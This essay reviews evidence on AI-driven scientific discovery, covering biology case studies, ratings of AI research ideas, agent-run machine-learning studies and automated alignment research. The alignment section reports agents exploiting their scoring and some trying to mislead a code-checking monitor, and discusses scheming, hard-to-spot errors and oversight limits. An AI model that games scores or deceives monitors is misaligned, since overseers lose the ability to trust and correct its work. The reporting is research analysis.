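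Penadés also knew the answer when he chose the question, so he knew which background was relevant and that an answer existed. His group had already done the experiments, so checking the system's answer required no new ones, as in the tests on withheld materials and DNA edits. The system's lower-ranked suggestions might have been a harder test. Penadés told the BBC that they all made sense and that his group was pursuing one of them that the group had not thought of.

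### The enzyme beside the repeats

In 2026, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterized reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. The biologists did not already know the answer. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), they gave Claude five examples of such enzymes but have not described their exact prompts.

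Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20, and wrote detailed reports on those 20. While reading raw DNA, one agent noticed an evenly spaced series of repeats near the gene for one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description.

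*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the repeated units are about 200 DNA letters long. They occur next to the genes for the enzyme and a partner protein in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Anthropic called the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

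Yoon and colleagues explain that noticing the pattern was useful because ordinary search programs sort sequences by features people choose in advance, and so miss any oddity nobody thought to include. Human experts can spot such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. If the unpublished prompts did not mention repeats, Claude found a kind of anomaly nobody had specified. The method was still familiar, but Claude applied it on a much larger scale than a person could.

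People did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they put the repeats into *E. coli* and found that the cells made small RNA molecules from them. Data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria showed the same thing. But nobody at Anthropic has shown that the reverse transcriptase is active or that it uses these RNAs. The experiments also did not test whether the system may be a new gene-editing mechanism, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council. Outside experts quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* called the finding early and incremental.

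Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had come across them in 2022, and in 2023 a company he advised filed a patent that included them. More than a year before the announcement, his group had also identified the RNA repeats and the partner protein, which Anthropic describes as Claude's key contribution. None of this was in a published paper, but Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

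Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. New York Times reporters, whose article was republished in The Irish Times, saw messages and other records that seemed to confirm Claude's extensive involvement in Mestre's research. The records show what Mestre told Claude but do not show what Anthropic did with that information. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* states that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work, and Mestre accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence.

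Other researchers had already identified the reverse transcriptase. The arrangement of enzyme, partner protein and repeats may have been new to the published literature, but Mestre's group already knew about it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems". The failure premise, however, concerns whether the result was new to Claude.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude found the system independently. In their records of the run, Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This makes it less likely that Claude simply recalled Mestre's description, but earlier knowledge could still have made jumbo phages seem worth a closer look. An outside search of the training data for Mestre's drafts would be better evidence, as would repeating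 the run with a model trained before he shared them. If Claude did find the system independently, Mestre's earlier discovery affects who deserves credit but not what the model can do.

The run's hit rate is unclear. Anthropic publicized one system out of 20 finalists, and the value of the other 19 is unknown.

### What scientists' ratings measure

Laboratories can test so few ideas that scientists mostly have to choose among them by judgement. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how scientists judge ideas from language models. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each preprint addressed and its background, and the team discarded any extract containing a sentence that closely resembled the preprint's own hypotheses. Twenty-six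 models then proposed their own hypotheses.

The team invited the preprints' authors to each rate five of these hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Models that did not reason before answering proposed very similar ideas. Reasoning models proposed a wider range of ideas, but Bao and colleagues could not establish whether theirs was wider or narrower than the human range.

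The models also rarely proposed a null hypothesis, such as "this gene has no effect on that disease". The abstract makes the stronger claim that no model does so spontaneously, but the detailed results show that every model did so less often than people, who don't do it often either. Bao and colleagues blame the training data, because scientists tend to publish positive findings, while failed experiments stay in laboratory notebooks and researchers' memories.

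Laboratory research is out of distribution for a language model in one way because failed experiments often go unpublished. A model that has read every paper on a protein may not know that three groups tried the obvious experiment and gave up. A new doctoral student doesn't know this either, but can ask a colleague. Developers could narrow this gap in the data with laboratory records and registers of failed replications, so it isn't evidence of a permanent limit.

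The ratings were biased, because scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for how good they thought each idea was. Bao and colleagues scored how similar the text of each idea was to the scientist's own hypothesis. Their model predicts that if this score rises by 0.2, the scientist's rating of the idea's probability rises by about 0.7 points on a nine-point scale, and the novelty rating falls by about 0.6.

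Some of this is reasonable. The researchers had usually gathered evidence for their own hypotheses, so a similar idea really was more likely to be true, and it was not new to them. But the result means that a novelty rating partly measures how unfamiliar the idea is to the person rating it. Penadés might have rated the co-scientist's best hypothesis low for novelty because his group had already thought of it, although nobody had published it. A chemist might give a high score to an idea that is standard in physics. The results of any study that asks experts whether AI ideas are novel will therefore depend on which experts it asks. A literature search avoids some of this problem, but it would have missed Mestre's unpublished work.

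The bias also makes it hard for unfamiliar ideas to reach the laboratory. Raters found an idea more novel but less probable the further it was from their own, and they gave probability more than twice as much weight as novelty when deciding whether to adopt it. The preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments. Scientists in these fields would probably not be the first to test a very original hypothesis from a model.

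Replacing the human raters with language models did not help. The team prompted three models to act as judges, and none had a correlation with the human ratings above 0.35. Existing methods did about as well as guessing when asked which of two ideas the scientist had found more novel. A small model trained on the ratings chose correctly 69% of the time in biology. For comparison, human peer reviewers agreed with each other on 61% of similar choices between conference papers. A trained judge could help a laboratory shorten its list, but its choices reflect scientists' preferences as well as their expertise, not the results of experiments.

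### Good answers and good projects

Scoring a test with recorded answers does not depend on the graders' taste. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) presented a test built from real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts divided the projects into typical tasks, such as planning the synthesis of a molecule, and wrote or collected 1,125 questions about them. In a second part, models had to carry out whole projects by proposing hypotheses, running simulations or experiments, and revising their ideas based on the results.

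The best scores on the questions were 75% in materials science, 71% in biology and 60% in both chemistry and physics. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions that are not set in a research context. Scores also varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning syntheses but only 23% on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data, which chemists do routinely.

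Models' scores on the questions poorly predicted how well they did on the projects. No single model was best at every project, and models did well on some projects despite low scores on the tasks involved. Song and colleagues attribute these successes to guided exploration and luck.

Feedback could produce such a result. Suppose a project needs five correct decisions and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. With no chance to correct a mistake, it will complete the project 17% of the time. If a simulation reveals each wrong decision and the model gets one more independent try, the figure rises to 62%. Each question in the first part of the test allows only one answer, so it doesn't measure the ability to recover from mistakes. In a laboratory, each correction may take another week.

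Asking several models is not a good substitute for feedback. The leading models from four companies tended to fail on the same tasks. In one set of 22 questions about making porous materials, all four models gave the same wrong answer to four questions, so a majority vote would not have corrected those errors.

Song and colleagues also found that more reasoning and larger models brought diminishing returns. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results can't establish whether 2026 models have closed the gap. Scores on the ARC puzzles rose so quickly that it would be risky to assume the gap remains. But practice puzzles for ARC can be made without a laboratory, and progress may be slower on tasks that require real measurements.

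### Ideas that researchers would not think of

Bao and colleagues argue that systems that draw only on published literature are "condemned to recombination". The citation studies showed that most successful human research is also recombination. A more useful question is whether a system can find good combinations that researchers would miss.

*Alien Science*, by Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, proposes a system for finding coherent research directions that researchers are unlikely to propose themselves. It splits papers into small conceptual units and groups recurring units into a shared vocabulary of "idea atoms". One model then estimates whether a set of atoms would make a coherent research direction. Another estimates the set's cognitive availability, which is how likely a typical researcher in the field would be to propose it, given what that researcher has worked on. The system selects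 sets with high coherence and low availability.

The cf-PICI puzzle illustrates the difference. The idea that the heads collect tails from other species' phages is coherent, and all its parts were in the literature. Specialists who assumed that head and tail came from the same cell were less likely to think of it. An outsider or a machine might not start from that assumption.

This approach defines novelty relative to a whole field, so it depends less on one rater's own ideas. It also gives "out of distribution" a concrete meaning that someone can apply before testing an idea, because availability is a probability learned from what researchers have done. The search space is large, since a vocabulary of 1,000 atoms would allow about 41 billion sets of four.

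Artiles and colleagues tried the method on about 7,500 recent papers on language models. Its proposals were more diverse than those of ordinary language models and remained coherent, though coherence is a much weaker standard than truth. The atoms also all come from existing papers, so the method cannot supply a concept that the field lacks.

A combination may be missing from the literature because it never occurred to researchers, or because several of them tried it, failed and didn't publish the result. An AI reading the literature can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to pay for an experiment to tell them apart.

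## Machine-learning research and alignment research

Most machine-learning experiments run on computers, so an AI system can often test its own ideas without waiting for a laboratory. It can write the code, train a small model and see the result within hours. If slow experiments were AI's main problem in biology, it should do much better in machine-learning research. So far it has done well at raising a score on a known metric, but badly at deciding what to measure and whether a result is meaningful.

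### Ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared untested research ideas from people and from a language model. They asked 49 researchers who work on language models and related systems to each propose one new way of prompting such models, across seven topics such as reducing bias or factual errors. For the same topics, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the writing would not reveal its source.

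Seventy-nine experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which were human. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The human writers may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea during the study. On average, the writers ranked their submitted idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

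Judging an untested idea is also difficult. When the team split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers chose their topics and were randomly assigned an idea, which came from an AI for 24 of them and from a human for 19. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper, which a new group of experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from an AI or a human.

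| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four ratings, and the AI ideas lost their lead. They also finished below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 ideas, these final differences could be due to chance.

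One reason for the fall is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals were also unrealistic. Six included human evaluation of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

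The model could easily generate unfamiliar ideas, but they worked less well than experts had expected. A lack of novelty was not the main problem, since the two groups ended with similar novelty ratings.

A large enough search might make up for this, but only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct. If 1% of distinct ideas are good, those 200 would include about two good ones, rather than the 40 or so expected from 4,000 distinct ideas. The system would then have to find those two, and the best automatic judge Si and colleagues tried agreed with the experts only 53% of the time. These results are for models from 2024 and for ideas about prompting, which were chosen to take few resources to test.

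### Six days with an unpublished question

By 2026, AI agents could carry out the experiments themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents could also answer a research question that has no score to improve. Developers had previously submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is partly luck. When the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

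Kirgis and colleagues instead used "shadow evaluations", in which they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the paper's results online or in its training data. The reviewers had spent months on the same question.

The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data, which is itself a distribution-shift problem. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments.

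The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

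The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses.

The agent working on distribution shift tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small tests with artificial data shifts. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It tested a few traits that seemed hand-picked, and David Africa, who reviewed the paper, found its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

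Small tests can lead to this kind of mistake. Suppose one of six approaches works, but a quick experiment detects a working approach only 30% of the time. An agent that tests each approach once will discard the right one in 70% of cases. If it then concludes that nothing works, all six results will seem to support that conclusion.

The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and over 15 rounds of revision their reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less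 attention than expert reviews do.

It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or distorted experiments to make a paper more convincing. The persona agent also made a small finding that interested the original authors. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

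Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its own harness. The model improved on the earlier attempt by using real shifted data, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. The team concluded that it too had made no novel contribution.

This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they acknowledge could have influenced the design. But the papers' problems were serious enough that other reviewers would probably have rejected them too. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

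The models tested are a more important limitation. Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 than its successor, Opus 5. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and their current result does not establish a lasting limit. Still, a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games can see when a level is solved, whereas the agents in this study went wrong when they had to judge for themselves whether an approach had failed.

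### OpenAI's "research intern"

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

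By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organization. But high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what they wrote. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure counts brief corrections as well as rescues, and OpenAI used another AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

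OpenAI warns that research as a whole is unlikely to speed up as much as these numbers indicate, because the work that is hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. This is consistent with the shadow evaluations. Agents can run the experiments a researcher asks for, but a researcher still has to choose the question and decide what the answer is worth. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

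### Why alignment research may be further from the training data

Some researchers hope to use AI for much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because these systems may improve faster than people can learn to control them. There are good reasons to think the ceiling argument applies especially strongly to this field.

The training data contain many proposals for aligning a system more capable than people, but no solution that researchers agree on. A model learning to solve this central problem has no equivalent of the thousands of correct proofs it can study when learning mathematics.

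Researchers also disagree about how to judge such proposals. They can measure how often a model lies on a particular test, but they have no agreed way to check an argument that a certain kind of training will keep a much more capable model honest.

The systems that matter most don't exist yet, so researchers have to experiment on current models, and the results may not hold for more capable ones. This makes the research out of distribution for people as well as for AI, since neither has studied systems that capable.

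One reply, from the blog of Jan Leike, an early advocate of automating alignment research, is that human-level automation needs little generalization. Developers can collect data from working alignment researchers and train a model to do the same work. Because its training examples would be alignment research, the model would not have to do anything unlike them.

If researchers make progress on alignment by reading papers, designing experiments and arguing about the results, a model could learn to do those things from records of their work. It could then do them faster than people, and many copies could work at once. This is a good answer to the claim that people can do alignment research but AI can't.

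There may not be enough complete examples, though. If 500 researchers each finished two projects a year, developers could collect 1,000 project records a year, whereas they can generate millions of practice puzzles for a test like ARC. Each record would contain many smaller decisions to learn from, but nobody would know which were right. A model trained to imitate researchers would also learn their mistakes, including any that the whole field shares.

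### Ten alignment failures that have a score

AI has made much more progress on alignment problems that have good tests. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on work they did through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They built agents from Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had failed the shadow evaluations, and asked them to find training methods that make small language models behave better.

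Each project targeted one type of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The agents had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for that behaviour. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares (the nth root of the product of n numbers), which rewarded methods that helped on every benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

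Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it cannot change after seeing the result.
3. A monitoring model checks the code. It rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or copies the answers of a stronger model.
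4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a chip suited to training AI.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The agents started each round in a fresh session with notes from earlier rounds, and continued until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours. Each cost about $4 an hour, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs and the other models involved.

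They made progress on all ten behaviours, although Chen and colleagues found that the amount varied widely:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
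| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
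| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |

A method could have achieved this by improving the model only on those particular benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the trained models beat the original ones for all ten failures. The gains also held when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better in almost every case on Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement did not carry over.

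In these tests, the fixes worked out of distribution, on new datasets, new scenarios and larger models, but this doesn't show that finding them was out-of-distribution work for the agents. There is evidence that it was not, because the agents produced new answers mostly by adapting known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and for power seeking, 95% used a standard family of training methods. When the team left out the literature survey in one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%.

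They could be more original when the team required it. In two extra runs, a judging model accepted only methods it considered novel. Its novelty scores for the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. On the Petri audit, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual method, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

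### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This does not show that the agents had better ideas, because they tested about 150 methods per failure, compared with about four from people. If the quality of every method, human or AI, were drawn independently from the same distribution, the best of the 154 would still come from the agents about 97% of the time, and they would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. The agents could also learn from each result, while the people never saw how their ideas had performed. For that reason, Chen and colleagues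 do not treat this as a direct comparison.

In a fairer test of human guidance, some of the agents started from a person's idea. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as 30 that did not. The agents did not seem to need a person to choose their direction, at least when they could use a benchmark to check within an hour or so whether a direction was good.

People still did important work before the runs started. They chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and read samples of questions and answers to make sure that each benchmark measured what it was supposed to. They also limited how much a method could damage the model's other abilities. This limit turned out to be fairly loose, since a method could lower the score on an instruction-following test by about 11 points and still pass. That score fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them.

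The team found agents trying to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In a few, the agent tried to mislead the monitor about what its code did. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

In an early study on a larger model, agents built from Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, their best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans in which each generation of AI helps align the next. But the audit covered only the ten failures the agents were trying to fix, while Anthropic's training had to address many others.

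The shadow evaluations are the most informative comparison because Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies. It failed when it had to decide for itself whether an approach was worth pursuing, and succeeded when a program scored each attempt. The studies also differed in their questions and harnesses, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that automatic scoring mattered more than how familiar the subject was.

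### Errors that reviewers would not notice

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about the parts of alignment research that no benchmark can score. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next, until the agents do most of the research. Before deploying a new system, developers would need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal).

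Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people tend to misjudge. It applies even if the research agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a current model implies about a more capable one. Developers can't find out by putting the more capable model in a position to do serious harm and seeing what happens.

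Another is to combine evidence that is not independent. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a system is safe, and ten studies each double the odds in favour of safety. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the remaining risk is about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, they may be worth no more than one study, in which case the odds are 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. Treating the studies as independent would then badly understate the risk, even if each one were sound given that assumption.

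Human researchers can make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why they would be harder to spot in AI research:

- Developers train models to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
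- An AI's solution may depend on arguments or concepts that people cannot follow.
- Agents that share the same training are likely to make the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

They add that agents can produce far more research than people have time to review carefully. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose an error, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error could be a dangerous system that developers have already deployed.

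This is an argument about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues have not measured whether AI errors are harder to find. In the shadow evaluations, experts easily saw what was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on harder tasks. Their first reason is the most convincing, because AlphaEvolve's searches already exploited weak checkers in this way, and a search checked by a person will likewise exploit what that person overlooks.

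If they are right, the limit is on what people can safely accept, regardless of what the agents can do. An agent might solve the problem, but its developers might be unable to tell its solution from a convincing mistake. A person would then have to keep checking the work, which would limit the agent's autonomy for a different reason than the one the ceiling argument gives.

### What a checker can and cannot settle

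The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research into three kinds by how people can evaluate the results, which helps to explain how both papers can be right. People can test empirical work with experiments and formal work with mathematics. Neither method helps much to evaluate conceptual work, such as an argument about how a future system would behave.

Work can introduce new concepts without being "conceptual" in Carlsmith's sense. Einstein's theory of relativity introduced several, but it would not qualify, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

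The ten alignment failures are empirical problems, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with conceptual work. They agree that agents can improve a score, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of alignment depends on judgements that a score cannot settle.

The boundary is not sharp, because empirical work relies on such judgements too. The novel method for sycophancy did at least as well as the usual one on the benchmarks but worse on the Petri audit, though the benchmarks and the audit are supposed to measure the same behaviour. Someone has to decide which is the better guide to how a model will treat its users, and rerunning them will not settle that.

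### Training on tasks that are easy to grade

Developers might be able to automate conceptual work without grading it. The forum post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* argues for training AI on research tasks that are easy to grade and relying on generalization to tasks that are hard to grade.

In human education, physics students spend years solving problems with known answers before working on one without. How hard a task is to grade depends on the graders as well as the task. An agent may need the same skills to interpret an experiment whether or not anyone can grade its interpretation, so a hard-to-grade task isn't necessarily far from the agent's training.

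Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They give the example of a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a better one. The model might learn a lot about what makes AI systems honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it could also learn to predict their flaws. Nobody could tell the difference without a reliable way to judge the new test, which the developers lacked from the start.

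They also argue that AI's success at writing doesn't show that such skills carry over. Good writing is hard to define, but people can recognize it, so developers can train models on human ratings. This method fails when people's ratings are systematically wrong.

The evidence from Opus 4.8 is mixed. Its skill at engineering, where a program either runs or doesn't, carried over to two unfamiliar research projects, but its judgement about which results to trust was weaker. This evidence comes from only one model, and people also learn research judgement slowly.

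Researchers could test the argument more directly by repeating the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models. Experts who have worked on the same question can grade those papers, which no program can do. If agents trained mainly on easy-to-grade tasks start to earn good reviews, that would be evidence that research judgement carries over. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments on problems that only specialists can grade. Researchers would use the specialists' answers to check whether various forms of AI assistance help non-specialists judge the work correctly.

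Such tests would still cover only work that experts can judge. An agent that performs well on them might also perform well on work that experts can't judge, or it might have learned to satisfy experts. Scalable oversight is a proposed solution that breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge more reliably. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim until they reach a single point that a person can check. According to Bowkis and colleagues, some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, and existing methods do not handle evidence whose errors are correlated.

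Research on making AI more capable needs these methods less, because developers can usually measure whether a new model is better. Chen and colleagues also expect harder alignment failures to appear only during work that lasts days, which would make each experiment much slower than their 30-minute training runs. AI could therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, even if it is equally good at both.

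## Strategy in games, business and policy

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professionals. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and the match. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but "when I saw this move, I changed my mind".

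### How self-play led to move 37

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on thousands of expert games to predict a human player's next move. AlphaGo then played different versions of itself thousands of times, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. A second network, the value network, learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position.

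During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations and gave each candidate move a score of roughly

Q + cP/(1 + N),

where P is the probability that a human would play the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, Q is the average estimated result of those tries, and c is a weight. The search kept trying the move with the highest score. At the start, a move that humans play 30% of the time would get a bonus 3,000 times as large as move 37's. But the bonus shrinks as N grows, so after many tries the score depends mostly on Q. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* concludes that the move must have had a very high estimated value to outweigh its low probability. That estimate came partly from the value network and partly from quickly playing the game out to the end.

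Move 37 was out of distribution relative to human games, but AlphaGo had also learned from games that no human had played. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. A system that can generate its own experience and determine the winner from the rules does not have to stay close to what people have done.

Envisioning calls the move a strategic concept. A single move is a new answer, and it is hard to establish a concept from one move, but professionals did play differently afterwards. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman Go program, to estimate how each move compared with the best one available. The quality of human moves had changed little in 66 years,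 then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the change, the first move that made a game differ from every earlier game in the data scored, on average, 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, it scored only 0.09 points lower.

Copying the programs does not fully explain the improvement. Human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although 99% of games no longer match any known sequence by move 21.

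### Superhuman programs in unusual positions

A program that finds unfamiliar moves can still fail when its opponent plays them. AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game until Lee played an unexpected 78th move. Its search handled the move badly, and it lost the game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The programs won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out without a computer's help. KataGo still had the underlying weakness after training against the attack.

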